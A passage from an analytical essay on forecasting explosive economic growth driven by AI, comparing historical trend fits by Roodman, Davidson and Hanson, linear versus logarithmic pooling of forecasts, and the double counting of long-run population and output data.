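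The usual reply is that complete ignorance poorly describes anyone's beliefs, and that evidence can narrow a range of weights that stops just short of 0% and 100%. One such sign would move a range of 1% to 99% to about 4% to 99.7%, which is barely narrower. Five independent signs would raise the lower end to 91%, but they may not arrive before a decision is due.

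## Which historical trend counts as the outside view

The illustrations so far have used a trend fitted to the past century of steady growth, which gives explosive growth by 2100 a probability of about 0.1%. Fits to longer records give it 50% or more than 90%. The forecaster therefore has to decide which part of the past is comparable with the future, and that choice can change the combined forecast more than the choice of weights can.

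The next table combines the growth model from the running illustration, which gives explosive growth a 60% probability, with three trend fits. The 50% and 95% figures are rounded from forecasts by Davidson and by David Roodman, his colleague at Open Philanthropy.

| Weight on the growth model | Record since 1900 (0.1%) | Davidson's multiplier model (about 50%) | Roodman's power law (about 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
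| 10% | 6% | 51% | 92% |
| 50% | 30% | 55% | 78% |
| 90% | 54% | 59% | 64% |

If the outside view is the record since 1900, raising the growth model's weight from 10% to 90% adds 48 points to the forecast. Keeping the weight at 10% but switching to the power law adds about 85 points. With the power law, giving the growth model more weight lowers the forecast.

### One history, several starting points

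Roodman (2020) assembled estimates of world output and of income per person in France in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. He uses France to represent the frontier because its records go back a long way and it was fairly rich in both Roman and modern times. His estimates imply the following average growth rates.

| Period | World output, yearly growth | French income per person, yearly growth |
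|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.04% | 0.005% |
| 1 to 1500 | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| 1500 to 1820 | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 1820 to 1913 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 1913 to 1973 | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| 1973 to 2019 | 3.4% | 1.3% |

The trend in world output growth depends on the starting year. Growth speeds up over time if the data start in 10,000 BCE or 1500, and looks nearly constant if they start in 1913. If they start in 1950, growth slows down, because output grew by 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973 and more slowly after that.

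The choice between output and income per person also matters. Between 1500 and 1820, nearly nine tenths of the growth in world output came from population growth. Since 1950, world output has also risen because poorer countries caught up, which can't continue forever. A forecaster interested in new technology therefore has reason to prefer income per person in frontier countries, although this report defines explosive growth in terms of total output.

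### A power law with random shocks

Roodman starts from the view that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, as population growth slows and fewer countries are left to catch up. He calls this an inside view and tests it against the long record. His model is a version of the power law described earlier, in which the growth rate equals *s* × *Y*^*h*. He adds a small constant for depreciation and a random shock at every moment. A positive shock makes the economy larger, and a larger economy grows faster, so one early shock can make all later growth happen sooner. The model therefore gives a distribution of possible histories instead of one curve.

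He chooses the parameters that make each observed figure as probable as possible, given the one before it. His preferred estimate of *h* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He then runs the model forward from 2019. In the median simulation, world output becomes infinite in 2047. Davidson gives 2043 as the median first year in which growth passes 30%, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

Roodman takes his model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that will eventually matter, such as limited natural resources. When he adds a resource that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy takes off and then collapses. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and he allows that the instability could end in a crash.

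The dates also depend on which figures he uses.

| Data | *h* | Median year in which the series becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
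| World population since 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 |
| World income per person since 10,000 BCE | 1.70 | 2028 |
| French income per person since 10,000 BCE | 0.95 | 2065 |

Roodman prefers one figure per decade because yearly data include booms and recessions, which can make the long-run tendency to accelerate look weaker than it is. He describes the preference as mild, yet it moves the date by 26 years. The table also shows that the steady modern trend does not come from measuring income per person, since world income per person gives the earliest date of all when the series starts in 10,000 BCE. It comes from starting the series late. (The model fits both income series badly. If it starts from income in 10,000 BCE, the typical simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BCE.)

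The preferred fit is already wrong about recent growth. With output in billions of dollars, it implies that growth in 2019 should have been

0.000147 × 73,640^0.552 = 0.071,

or about 7%. World output actually grew by about 3.6% a year in the 2010s. On the fit's central path growth would be near 10% by 2026, about three times the IMF's forecast for the year. Roodman reports the problem himself. When he fits the model only to the data before each observation, growth during the first century of the industrial revolution comes out unusually high and growth since 1960 unusually low.

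The forecast date has also moved as new data arrived. With the same series cut off in 2000, the median year of infinite output is 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data moves the median to 2047. An older power law has done worse. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date is now weeks away, and according to Open Philanthropy, population growth has halved since its peak of 2.1% a year in 1968.

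### Growth in separate modes

Under a power law, growth speeds up smoothly. The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead describes the same history as three modes, hunting, farming and industry, each growing at its own constant rate. In his estimates, each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before and increased world output by a factor of a few hundred before the next took over.

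Total output can accelerate even if each mode of production within it grows at a constant rate. For example, farming might start at 1,000 and grow by 0.1% a year, while industry starts at 1 and grows by 5%. Total output then grows by about 0.1% a year at first, 0.6% after a century and 4.7% after two centuries. It never becomes infinite, and industry would be unnoticeable in the total for the first few decades.

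Hanson says the pattern only weakly suggests that a new mode might appear within the next century, with the economy doubling in days. He put the doubling time of the industrial economy at about 15 years, and a hundredth of that is 55 days. An economy that doubles every 55 days grows about a hundredfold in a year, so this outside view predicts much faster growth than the 30% a year that counts as explosive.

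The obvious weakness is that three modes give only two transitions. The prediction also changed quickly. Two years earlier, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson had expected a transition within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. Davidson doubts that anyone could find a pattern in so few breaks, even if there is one. I think the modes are better evidence that growth can change abruptly than of when it will or by how much.

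### Drawing on past changes in growth

Davidson's growth multiplier model assumes that future changes in the growth rate will resemble past ones, without assuming a smooth curve or a fixed set of modes. It uses a list of past changes, each measured over a period in which world output grew by a fixed factor *r*. A simulation starts from today's growth rate and, each time output grows by the factor *r*, multiplies the rate by a change drawn at random from the list.

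Suppose *r* is 1.6 and history contains only four changes, in which growth doubled, rose by half, stayed the same and fell by a fifth. These are two possible futures.

| Stage | Fast future | Years at that rate | Slow future | Years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3% | 15.9 | 3% | 15.9 |
| After draw 1 | 6% (× 2) | 8.1 | 2.4% (× 0.8) | 19.8 |
| After draw 2 | 9% (× 1.5) | 5.5 | 2.4% (× 1) | 19.8 |
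| After draw 3 | 18% (× 2) | 2.8 | 1.9% (× 0.8) | 24.7 |
| After draw 4 | 36% (× 2) | | 1.9% (× 1) | |

The fast future reaches explosive growth after 32 years. In the slow one, the same four draws take 80 years, because each draw comes after output has grown by another 60%, and that takes longer when growth is slow. Slow growth therefore postpones the next chance of an acceleration. If growth fell to 0.1% a year, the next draw would come after 470 years.

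With the real historical changes, Davidson's median date for explosive growth is 2093. He finds a 10% chance that it happens by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens.

Davidson's median is 50 years later than Roodman's, and much of the gap comes from the starting point. Davidson's model starts from actual growth, while Roodman's infers a growth rate from the size of the economy and gets 7%. Without the random shocks, a power law with *h* = 0.55 passes 30% around 2038 if it starts at 7% in 2019, and around 2073 if it starts at 3%. For a forecast that begins today, Davidson's starting point is clearly better.

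His model still gives a change in growth in 3000 BCE the same weight as one in 1950, so he adds a discount rate. With a rate of 0.9, each change gets 90% of the weight of the next one. The table shows how far this delays the median date when *r* is 1.6. The middle column is a rough count from Roodman's series, in which output has grown by a factor of 1.6 about 23 times since 10,000 BCE. The latest five changes in that series all concern growth since the 1930s.

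| Discount rate | Weight on the latest five changes | Delay in the median date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | None |
| 0.9 | 45% | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 68% | 46 years |
| 0.7 | 83% | 190 years |

If the median without discounting is near 2093, even the mildest discount moves it past 2100. The strongest moves it so late that the forecast for this century is hardly different from the standard story. We can't tell from the growth record whether 0.9 or 0.7 is right. A discount rate works like a gradual start date, and people who disagree about one will usually disagree about the other.

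### Reasons to prefer one record

Modern data are more reliable than older data. Roodman uses error estimates of 1% for 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Many of the oldest figures are partly assumptions. He sets income per person in 10,000 BCE at $400 a year, a subsistence level, and fills most gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, world income per person falls in his series during the century of the Black Death, when historians think European incomes rose. He also found that a prehistoric population estimate of 500,000, which Hanson had preferred, should have been 9.65 million under its author's own assumptions.

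Roodman gives the oldest figures a third of the weight of modern ones and checks how much errors in them would change his forecast. Cutting the earliest figures to about 37% of their value, with smaller cuts for later ones, moves the median year of infinite output from 2047 to 2050. Raising them by a similar proportion moves it to 2043. This suggests the forecast isn't very sensitive to errors that all go in the same direction, but it doesn't test whether the acceleration was smooth.

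Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed drafts of Davidson's report, doubts the early data for that reason. He suggests that growth may have changed in one slow step between about 1500 and 1900. Davidson thinks this account would probably need another step when farming began. If Garfinkel is right, a power law fitted to the whole record combines periods that had little to do with each other.

One piece of evidence for a smooth acceleration doesn't depend on ancient output figures. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were isolated from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as it should if more people produce more ideas. The two rankings would match by chance only once in 120 times. But Davidson notes that Eurasia may instead have led because it had better plants and animals to domesticate.

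The relevance of the early data is harder to judge than their quality, because it depends on whether AI workers would restore the link between output and population that broke around 1880. If they would, the early data may be the only record of an economy with a similar feedback loop. Otherwise, the break is a strong reason to discard the early data, and Roodman's 7% shows the kind of error that keeping them can produce.

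Choosing between the records on these grounds requires a view about what AI will be able to do, which is an inside view. The two kinds of forecast are therefore not fully independent, even if they share no data.

Past accuracy does not show which trend to use. A forecaster in 1820 who extended the growth of the previous three centuries would have underestimated world output in 2019 by a factor of about 54. Von Foerster's 1960 extrapolation of an accelerating trend was far too high. Econometric projections from data since 1900 have been reasonably accurate, but nobody has tested them across a change as large as the industrial revolution.

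People who agree on the data can still choose different curves to fit it. *Is Growth Additive?*, by Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), argues that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains one point a year, its growth rate is 1% now and 0.5% a century later. Their statistical comparison selects the additive model even when they start by assuming it is unlikely. An outside view based on their curve would therefore imply a falling rate of productivity growth instead of the steady rate in the usual modern trend.

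Their result concerns productivity, but world output also depends on workers and capital. In older data, Philippon (2023) finds in *Additive Growth* that yearly productivity gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A curve that predicts slowing growth therefore needs three upward breaks to fit the past, and the forecaster still has to decide whether there will be a fourth.

### Does averaging over records solve the problem?

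Forecasters who can't choose a record can average over several. With equal weights on the three trend fits in the opening table, the probability of explosive growth by 2100 is

(0.1% + 50% + 95%) / 3 = about 48%.

Averaging the three projections avoids relying on a single start date, and it is more honest than presenting any one of them as "the" outside view. But the result depends on which projections are included. Adding a second projection from data since 1900 lowers the average to about 36%, and leaving out Roodman's fit lowers it to about 25%. The average also gives a third of the weight to a model that has been wrong by a factor of two about recent growth. Davidson's discount rate has a similar limitation, because it averages over the whole record but the forecaster still has to choose how quickly to discount old evidence.

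A forecaster who averages therefore still has to make the choice, but at a different step. Splitting the future into scenarios may work better. The forecaster could use the modern record for scenarios in which the link between output and the number of workers stays broken, and the long record for scenarios in which AI restores it.

Even then, the long record can supply only part of the forecast. Roodman's date of 2043 assumes that the old feedback loop never stopped, so it doesn't apply to a loop that restarts with AI. The exponent *h* might still carry over. If the loop restarted in 2045 with growth at 3% and *h* at 0.55, growth would take about 54 years to reach 30%, which puts explosive growth at the very end of the century. For it to come much sooner, AI workers would have to multiply faster than people did. That may well happen, but the reason to expect it comes from a growth model,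 not the historical record.

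## Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Nearly every combined forecast so far has used the linear pool, which averages probabilities. The logarithmic pool, which averages log odds, can give a probability hundreds of times lower from the same inputs and weights. The two rules differ most when one model assigns an event a probability near zero and the other assigns it a high one, as is usually the case with explosive growth.

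### The two formulas

Let *p*₁ be the growth model's probability of explosive growth, *p*₂ the trend fit's, and *w* the weight on the growth model. The linear pool is

*p* = *w* × *p*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *p*₂.

The logarithmic pool works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The rule is

pooled odds = (odds₁)^*w* × (odds₂)^(1 − *w*).

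With equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the two forecasts' odds, which is the square root of their product. People often call this "averaging log odds" because taking logarithms turns the formula into an ordinary weighted average.

The table keeps the growth model's probability of explosive growth at 60%, which is odds of 1.5, weights the two forecasts equally, and varies only the trend fit. If the trend fit gives explosive growth a probability of 0.1%, its odds are about 0.001. The geometric mean of the two odds is √(1.5 × 0.001) = 0.0387, which converts to a probability of 0.0387 / 1.0387 = 3.7%.

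| Trend fit's probability | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.5% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 30.05% | 3.7% |
| One in a million | 30.00% | 0.12% |
| Zero | 30% | Zero |

Cutting a small probability further hardly changes the linear pool, as in the earlier illustration, but in the logarithmic pool each hundredfold cut reduces the result about tenfold. If the trend fit gives a probability of exactly zero and has some weight, the result is zero whatever probability the growth model gives. The rule isn't biased against fast growth, though, because a model that gave an explosion a probability of one would likewise make the result one.

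### What each rule is for

The linear pool, which averages probabilities, suits rival models when one of them is right and nobody knows which. The growth model contributes 30 percentage points to the combined probability because it may be the right model. The trend fit's confidence can't reduce that contribution, because it matters only if the trend fit is right.

The logarithmic pool suits people who have seen the same evidence but interpret it differently. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend it for this case because it is externally Bayesian, meaning that pooling before an update gives the same answer as pooling after it.

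Suppose two economists have read the same studies and put the probability of explosive growth at 60% and 0.1%. They then hear news that both consider four times as likely if growth is going to explode as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each economist's odds by four, and the logarithmic pool of the new odds gives 13.4%. Pooling first and then multiplying the pooled odds by four gives the same result, because the weights are powers that add up to one, so 4^*w* × 4^(1 − *w*) = 4.

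The linear pool with equal weights gives 43% if the economists update on the news before pooling and 63% if they pool before updating. Dietrich and List point out that somebody could influence such a forecast by choosing when to release the news.

Critics of the logarithmic pool reply that the weights should also change when the news arrives. The economist at 60% expected the news more than the other did, by a ratio of 2.8 to 1.003. Multiplying the equal weights by these figures raises that economist's weight to 74%, and the linear pool then gives 63% whether the forecasts are combined before or after the news. The reply is right for rival models, because Bayesian model averaging updates its weights this way. It is less persuasive for two people who have read the same studies, since neither of them need have the right model.

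The difference is clearest when the rules combine whole distributions. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who each toss the same coin 100 times without seeing the other's results. One sees 70 heads and the other 30. The linear pool of their opinions has two peaks, near 70% and 30%, while the logarithmic pool has a single peak at 50%. The logarithmic pool is much closer to the truth, because together they saw 100 heads in 200 tosses.

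For growth, the same behaviour is a fault, because growth will probably not settle between the two models' forecasts, whereas a coin's bias may well lie between two people's estimates. If the trend fit is a bell curve centred on 2% growth and the growth model is an equally wide one centred on 30%, their logarithmic pool is a bell curve centred on 16%, the same figure that averaging the point forecasts gave.

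Neither rule suits people who hold separate pieces of evidence. If two experts start at 50%, and independent evidence moves each of them to 25%, the combined evidence justifies 10%, but either average gives 25%. In an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, three players each draw one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two look at their own cards and each give the third a 50% chance of winning. So neither holds the king, and the third player is certain to win, but any average of the two forecasts is 50%.

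### Probabilities that don't add up

Averaging log odds for each event separately can produce inconsistent probabilities. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging their log odds gives every event about 32.5%, and the total is 97.4% instead of 100%.

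The usual fix is to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. The next table does this for the earlier example of the fastest yearly growth by 2100, in which the trend fit gave the three ranges probabilities of 99.5%, 0.4% and 0.1%, and the growth model gave them 30%, 10% and 60%.

| Fastest yearly growth | Linear pool | Log odds averaged row by row | Logarithmic pool of all three rows |
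|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 64.8% | 90.2% | 92.5% |
| 10% to 30% | 5.2% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| Above 30% | 30.1% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Total | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |

(The linear column adds up to 100.1% because of rounding.)

Rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 100% but raises the probability of explosive growth from 3.7% to 4.1%, only because the forecaster also asked about growth between 10% and 30%. The essay's objection is that a forecast shouldn't depend on which other questions people ask. Pettigrew and Weisberg accept this dependence because a geometric pool is defined only for a chosen list of possibilities. The effect here is small compared with the gap between 4% and 30%, but a forecaster who uses the rule should fix the list of outcomes before looking at the results.

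The linear pool avoids the problem. Dietrich and List cite a proof that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, it is the only rule that keeps unanimous opinions unchanged and makes each event's pooled probability depend only on the forecasters' probabilities for that event.

### Sevilla's case for odds, and his exception

In 2021 the researcher Jaime Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default way to combine forecasts, partly because of external Bayesianity and partly because of how the rule treats extreme forecasts. In his example, an outsider gives an event 10%, and an insider with privileged information gives it either one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The linear pool gives about 5% in both cases, so it barely reflects the difference between the insider's two forecasts. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1.0% and 0.3%, respectively.

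He gave most weight to the evidence from scored forecasts. Ville Satopää and colleagues tested several rules on forecasts by 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the average and the median. It did better still with "extremizing", which raises the pooled odds to a power above one and so pushes the forecast away from 50%. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), cites the same study as evidence that the logarithmic pool often outperforms the linear one, although forecasters use the linear pool far more.

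Another comparison used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. With more weight on recent forecasts, the average squared error was 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.122 for the mean of probabilities. Without that weighting, the mean of probabilities had an error of 0.138, so giving recent forecasts more weight reduced the error more than switching to the geometric mean of odds did.

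Critics suspect that averaging odds does better partly because forecasters are underconfident. It usually gives a more extreme result than averaging probabilities, which helps if the individual forecasts are too close to 50%, as they were on Metaculus before 2020. Sevilla tested this by extremizing both averages, using the power that worked best for each. Their squared errors were then equal, but averaging odds still did slightly better on the log score. He chose the powers after the outcomes were known, so the test is suggestive at most.

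Sevilla also makes an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, for which he recommends the mean of probabilities. His example is a forecaster who estimates when transformative AI will arrive, first assuming that it will come from methods like today's and then assuming that it will come from emulated minds. The trend fit and the growth model match this description fairly well, since the first assumes that growth will follow the same pattern as it has since 1900 and the second assumes that AI workers will change it. Sevilla and his critics therefore give the same advice on this question.

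His default applies better to forecasts by people who have weighed all the considerations, such as Davidson's 30% for explosive growth and the even odds of Erdil and Besiroglu. But the choice of rule hardly matters for these two forecasts, since the linear pool gives 40% and the logarithmic pool 39.6%. If a third forecaster said 0.1%, the results would differ widely again, with the linear pool giving 27% and the logarithmic pool 7%.

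Ord objects that averaging odds can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain and another is worth 500 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. Two experts give the event probabilities of 10% and 0.1%. Averaging the probabilities makes the gamble worth about 25, while averaging the odds makes it worth about 5, so a forecaster who averages odds turns it down. If the more sceptical expert had said one in a billion, that forecaster would reject the gamble even with a prize of 500,000. Ord finds this absurd, since there is a fair chance that the expert who said 10% is right. His reasoning assumes that one expert is right and the other wrong, which is doubtful for two well-informed people but close to the truth for a trend fit and a growth model.

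### The link with scoring rules

A scoring rule penalises or rewards a forecast once the outcome is known. It is "proper" if forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, show that proper scoring rules have matching ways of pooling forecasts. The quadratic rule, which penalises squared error, matches the linear pool, and the logarithmic rule matches the logarithmic pool.

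One baseline is to pick one of the two models at random and use its probability. The matching pool improves on this baseline by the largest margin that can be guaranteed whichever outcome occurs. The table shows the penalties when the growth model gives 60% and the trend fit gives 0.1%.

| Scoring rule and forecast | Penalty if growth explodes | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, model picked at random | 0.579 | 0.180 |
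| Quadratic, linear pool (30%) | 0.489 | 0.090 |
| Logarithmic, model picked at random | 3.709 | 0.459 |
| Logarithmic, logarithmic pool (3.7%) | 3.289 | 0.038 |

In either case, the linear pool improves the score by 0.09 and the logarithmic pool by 0.42. No other forecast guarantees as large an improvement under the same scoring rule.

Neyman and Roughgarden treat the choice of scoring rule as a value judgement about how much small probabilities matter. If growth explodes, a forecaster who said one in a million does only slightly worse on the quadratic rule than one who said 1% (a penalty of 1.00 against 0.98). On the logarithmic rule the penalties are 13.8 and 4.6. Someone who prices insurance against rare disasters needs to distinguish such forecasts. The finance ministry in the earlier illustration does not, because it would do nothing at any probability below 7.7%. The quadratic rule,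 and so the linear pool, suits it better. The choice of pooling rule also affects what the ministry does, since it would do nothing at 3.7% but draft the standby law at 30%.

The result guarantees an improvement over picking a model at random, but it doesn't show which pool will be more accurate. Averaging odds scored better on the Metaculus questions under both scoring rules.

### Should the trend fit have a veto?

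Letting one person's zero veto a state of the world is sometimes correct. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) examines people who start with the same probabilities, learn different true facts and then announce their new probabilities for every possible state. If one of them gives a state zero probability, that person has learned something that rules it out. In this setting, the geometric pool gives the same answer as updating on everyone's facts together.

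Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate this with two tosses of a coin. One person sees that the first toss is heads and another sees that the second is tails, so together they know the result is heads then tails. The geometric pool gives that result a probability of 100%. The linear pool gives it a third and spreads the other two thirds over results that one of them has ruled out. Pettigrew and Weisberg doubt that the example is a strong argument for geometric pooling, because other rules pass the same test and people who share such detailed probabilities have in effect already revealed their evidence.

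The trend fit's tiny probability comes from the assumed shape of the curve, which the modern data are too few to check, rather than from a fact of this kind. The fatter-tailed curve from the earlier calculation gave 30% growth about one chance in 75,000. If the growth model gives 30% growth a 60% probability, replacing the bell curve with the fatter-tailed one raises the logarithmic pool's probability from practically zero to 0.4%, while the linear pool's stays at 30%. A forecaster using the logarithmic pool would therefore let an untested choice of curve determine the answer.

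*Average probabilities, not log odds* uses an example to show why a very small probability need not reflect strong evidence. One expert treats a coin as fair, so any particular sequence of 20 tosses has a probability of about one in a million. Another gives one such sequence a probability of 10%. The second expert is claiming special knowledge, although the first gave the more extreme number. A trend fit resembles the first expert because the model gives explosive growth a low probability by default, without any information about AI.

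In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden defend taking confident forecasts seriously, assuming the forecasters are calibrated. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 0.1% chance happen about one time in a thousand. A calibrated forecaster who says 0.1% therefore has strong evidence, while one who says 50% on a yes-or-no question may have none, so pooling the two at 3% makes more sense than 25%. But testing whether 0.1% forecasts are calibrated takes thousands of forecasts, far more than the modern growth record can supply.

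They also warn that the logarithmic pool scores very badly if one forecaster gives a tiny probability to an event that then happens. With the trend fit giving explosive growth a one-in-a-million chance, the logarithmic pool's penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule would be 6.7 if growth exploded, against 1.2 for the linear pool. If growth didn't explode, the logarithmic pool would do better by about 0.36. Anyone who thinks the chance of explosive growth is above roughly 6% should therefore expect the linear pool to score better, even under the scoring rule that matches the logarithmic pool.

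The economist Benjamin Jones called 30% growth very unlikely after considering AI, bottlenecks and the adoption of new technology. A low probability based on such reasons should lower the forecast more than a low probability from the tail of a trend fit, though no argument of this kind justifies a probability of one in a million.

### Correcting the tail before pooling

The simplest remedy is to include the possibility that the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that the trend fit no longer describes the economy, and would give explosive growth 20% in that case. The trend fit's 0.1% then becomes

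0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.1%.

The next table applies this correction before taking the logarithmic pool with the growth model's 60%, at equal weights.

| Trend fit's own probability | No correction | 5% chance that the fit is wrong | 20% chance that the fit is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 11% | 20% |
| One in a million | 0.12% | 11% | 20% |
| Zero | Zero | 11% | 20% |

After the correction, the model's own tail no longer matters. The result depends on the chance that the model is wrong and on what would happen in that case, both of which people can at least discuss. Davidson made a similar allowance when he gave explosive growth a 2% chance even without AI that can replace workers. The correction is itself a small linear pool, so anyone who accepts it accepts linear pooling for doubts about whether a model applies.

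A weaker remedy is never to give a possible event a probability of zero, which the statistician Dennis Lindley called "Cromwell's rule". But a probability of one in 10¹³⁰ satisfies the rule and would still pull the combined probability almost to zero. Setting a minimum such as 1% for every model works better, but the minimum largely determines the answer. In the first table, a minimum of 1% gives a combined probability of 11%, and a minimum of 0.1% gives 3.7%.

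A forecaster with several people's opinions can use both rules. Each person first combines the rival models with a linear pool, using their own weights, and the forecaster then averages the people's odds. Suppose the growth model still gives 60% and the trend fit 0.1%, and one economist gives the growth model a weight of 50% while another gives it 5%. The economists' own forecasts are then about 30% and 3.1%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 10.5%. Averaging their probabilities instead would give 16.6%. The trend fit can no longer pull the combined forecast close to zero by itself, because each economist has already allowed for the chance that it is wrong. The remaining gap between 10.5% and 16.6% comes from how much the forecaster trusts a sceptic who has considered both models.

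## Counting the same historical data twice

A power law fitted to ten thousand years of output and a growth model with AI workers both imply that explosive growth this century is fairly likely. Their agreement justifies extra confidence only if the two forecasts rest on different evidence. If the growth modeller chose the model's parameters to match the same ten thousand years of output, the second forecast largely repeats the first.

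### Where the long-run figures come from

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so a larger population invents more. It also assumes that technology limits how many people the land can feed. Together, these assumptions imply that population grows faster the larger it is. Kremer tested this on estimates of world population, most of them from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and found that each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher.

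De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, multiplied Kremer's population figures by estimates of income per person to get world output. Later work on long-run growth uses these sources or closely related ones.

| Work | What it does | Long-run data |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Tests a growth model | Population, mostly from McEvedy and Jones |
| De Long | Estimates world output | Kremer's population figures |
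| Hanson | Fits separate growth modes | De Long's output figures, with other population estimates before 10,000 BCE |
| Charles Jones's 2001 model | Fits a growth model with ideas and birth rates | Population and income per person since 25,000 BCE |
| Roodman | Fits a power law | Population from McEvedy and Jones to 1400, income from the economic historian Angus Maddison |
| Davidson | Explains the acceleration by a loop from ideas to output to people | Roodman's output figures |

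Other population estimates would not help much. Roodman lists more than a dozen sources and says authors have copied or adjusted one another's figures, which rarely differ by more than 30%. De Long also found the estimates close together and warned that this doesn't make them correct, "just that they are the same".

The early output figures add very little to the population figures. Roodman's preferred series has 36 values for world output, 21 of them from before 1500. Only two of those 21, for 1 CE and 1000 CE, use a separate estimate of income. The other 19 rest on the subsistence income and the population-based estimates described earlier. For the years between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, his method amounts to

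output = 1.6 × (population / 4)^1.04,

with output in billions of dollars and population in millions. In 3000 BCE there were about 14 million people, which gives 5.9, exactly the figure in his table. His power law has an exponent of 0.55 for output and 0.56 for population, and the match is no surprise, since for most of the period they are almost the same series.

De Long's output figures for years before 1820 use population twice. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person. He assumed that this relationship also held earlier, so he estimated pre-1820 income per person from population growth, then multiplied it by population to get output.

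Even the separate estimates of ancient income rest on little data. According to Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*, one estimate for the Roman Empire takes its wage data from a price edict of 301 CE and two groups of papyri. It values a subsistence diet at $400 a year, the same figure Roodman uses for 10,000 BCE.

None of this shows that the acceleration is an illusion. Kremer worried that the people who compiled the data might have had a theory in mind, but McEvedy and Jones seem to have expected population to jump after a major invention and then level off. That expectation would make a steady acceleration harder to find. When Kremer dropped the data from before 200 BCE, his estimate hardly changed.

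Growth models use the same history to set their parameters. Kremer's more general model has one exponent for how strongly invention responds to population and another for how strongly it responds to existing technology. He estimated them at 1.2 and 0.4 by combining the historical acceleration with the steady growth of recent decades. With two parameters set to match two trends, the model had to fit both, so its agreement with either is no evidence for it.

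Roodman's paper also contains a growth model, separate from his power law, in which the growth of population, machines, skills and technology all depends on output. He took the exponent for technology from Jones's 2001 model, which Jones had fitted to long-run history. He also chose the starting values so that the economy takes off around 1800. It takes off if three of the inputs start at 0.03117, but never does if they start at 0.03107. Roodman says the simulation is an illustration, and treating its take-off date as a successful prediction would count the industrial revolution twice.

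### What double counting does to a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives the feedback loop a 10% chance of being real, and the long acceleration of output is four times as likely if the loop is real as if it isn't. That four is the likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor in model averaging. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by four gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%.

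The forecaster then reads about a growth model with the same loop that also reproduces the acceleration. If the forecaster treats this as new evidence with another likelihood ratio of four, the odds become 16 to 9 and the probability rises to 64%. But the model adds no new historical data, so the probability should stay at 31%.

Often the overlap is partial. The correct likelihood ratio is then the product of the two ratios divided by the ratio for the evidence they share:

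combined ratio = (first ratio × second ratio) / shared ratio.

| Ratio for the shared evidence | Combined ratio | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (everything shared) | 4 | 31% |
| 2 (partly shared) | 8 | 47% |
| 1 (nothing shared) | 16 | 64% |

The formula assumes that the unshared parts are independent. The formula also prevents the opposite mistake of dismissing the growth model because it "uses the same data." A forecaster who did that would stay at 31%, which is too low if the model also draws on good evidence of its own.

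The error is harder to notice when the first count is already part of the prior. In the earlier illustration of Bayesian weights, data from before 1900 favoured the loop by ten to one and raised the growth model's weight from 20% to 71%. But many people would start at 20% because they have seen the chart of world output. If their 20% already reflects the long record, it should stay at 20%. To apply the ten-to-one ratio correctly, they would have to start from the weight they would have given the model before seeing the record, which works out at about 2.4%.

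### How many forecasts five forecasts make

The same problem affects averages of point forecasts. Suppose *n* forecasts have errors of the same typical size and every pair has correlation ρ (rho). If each error has variance σ², the variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

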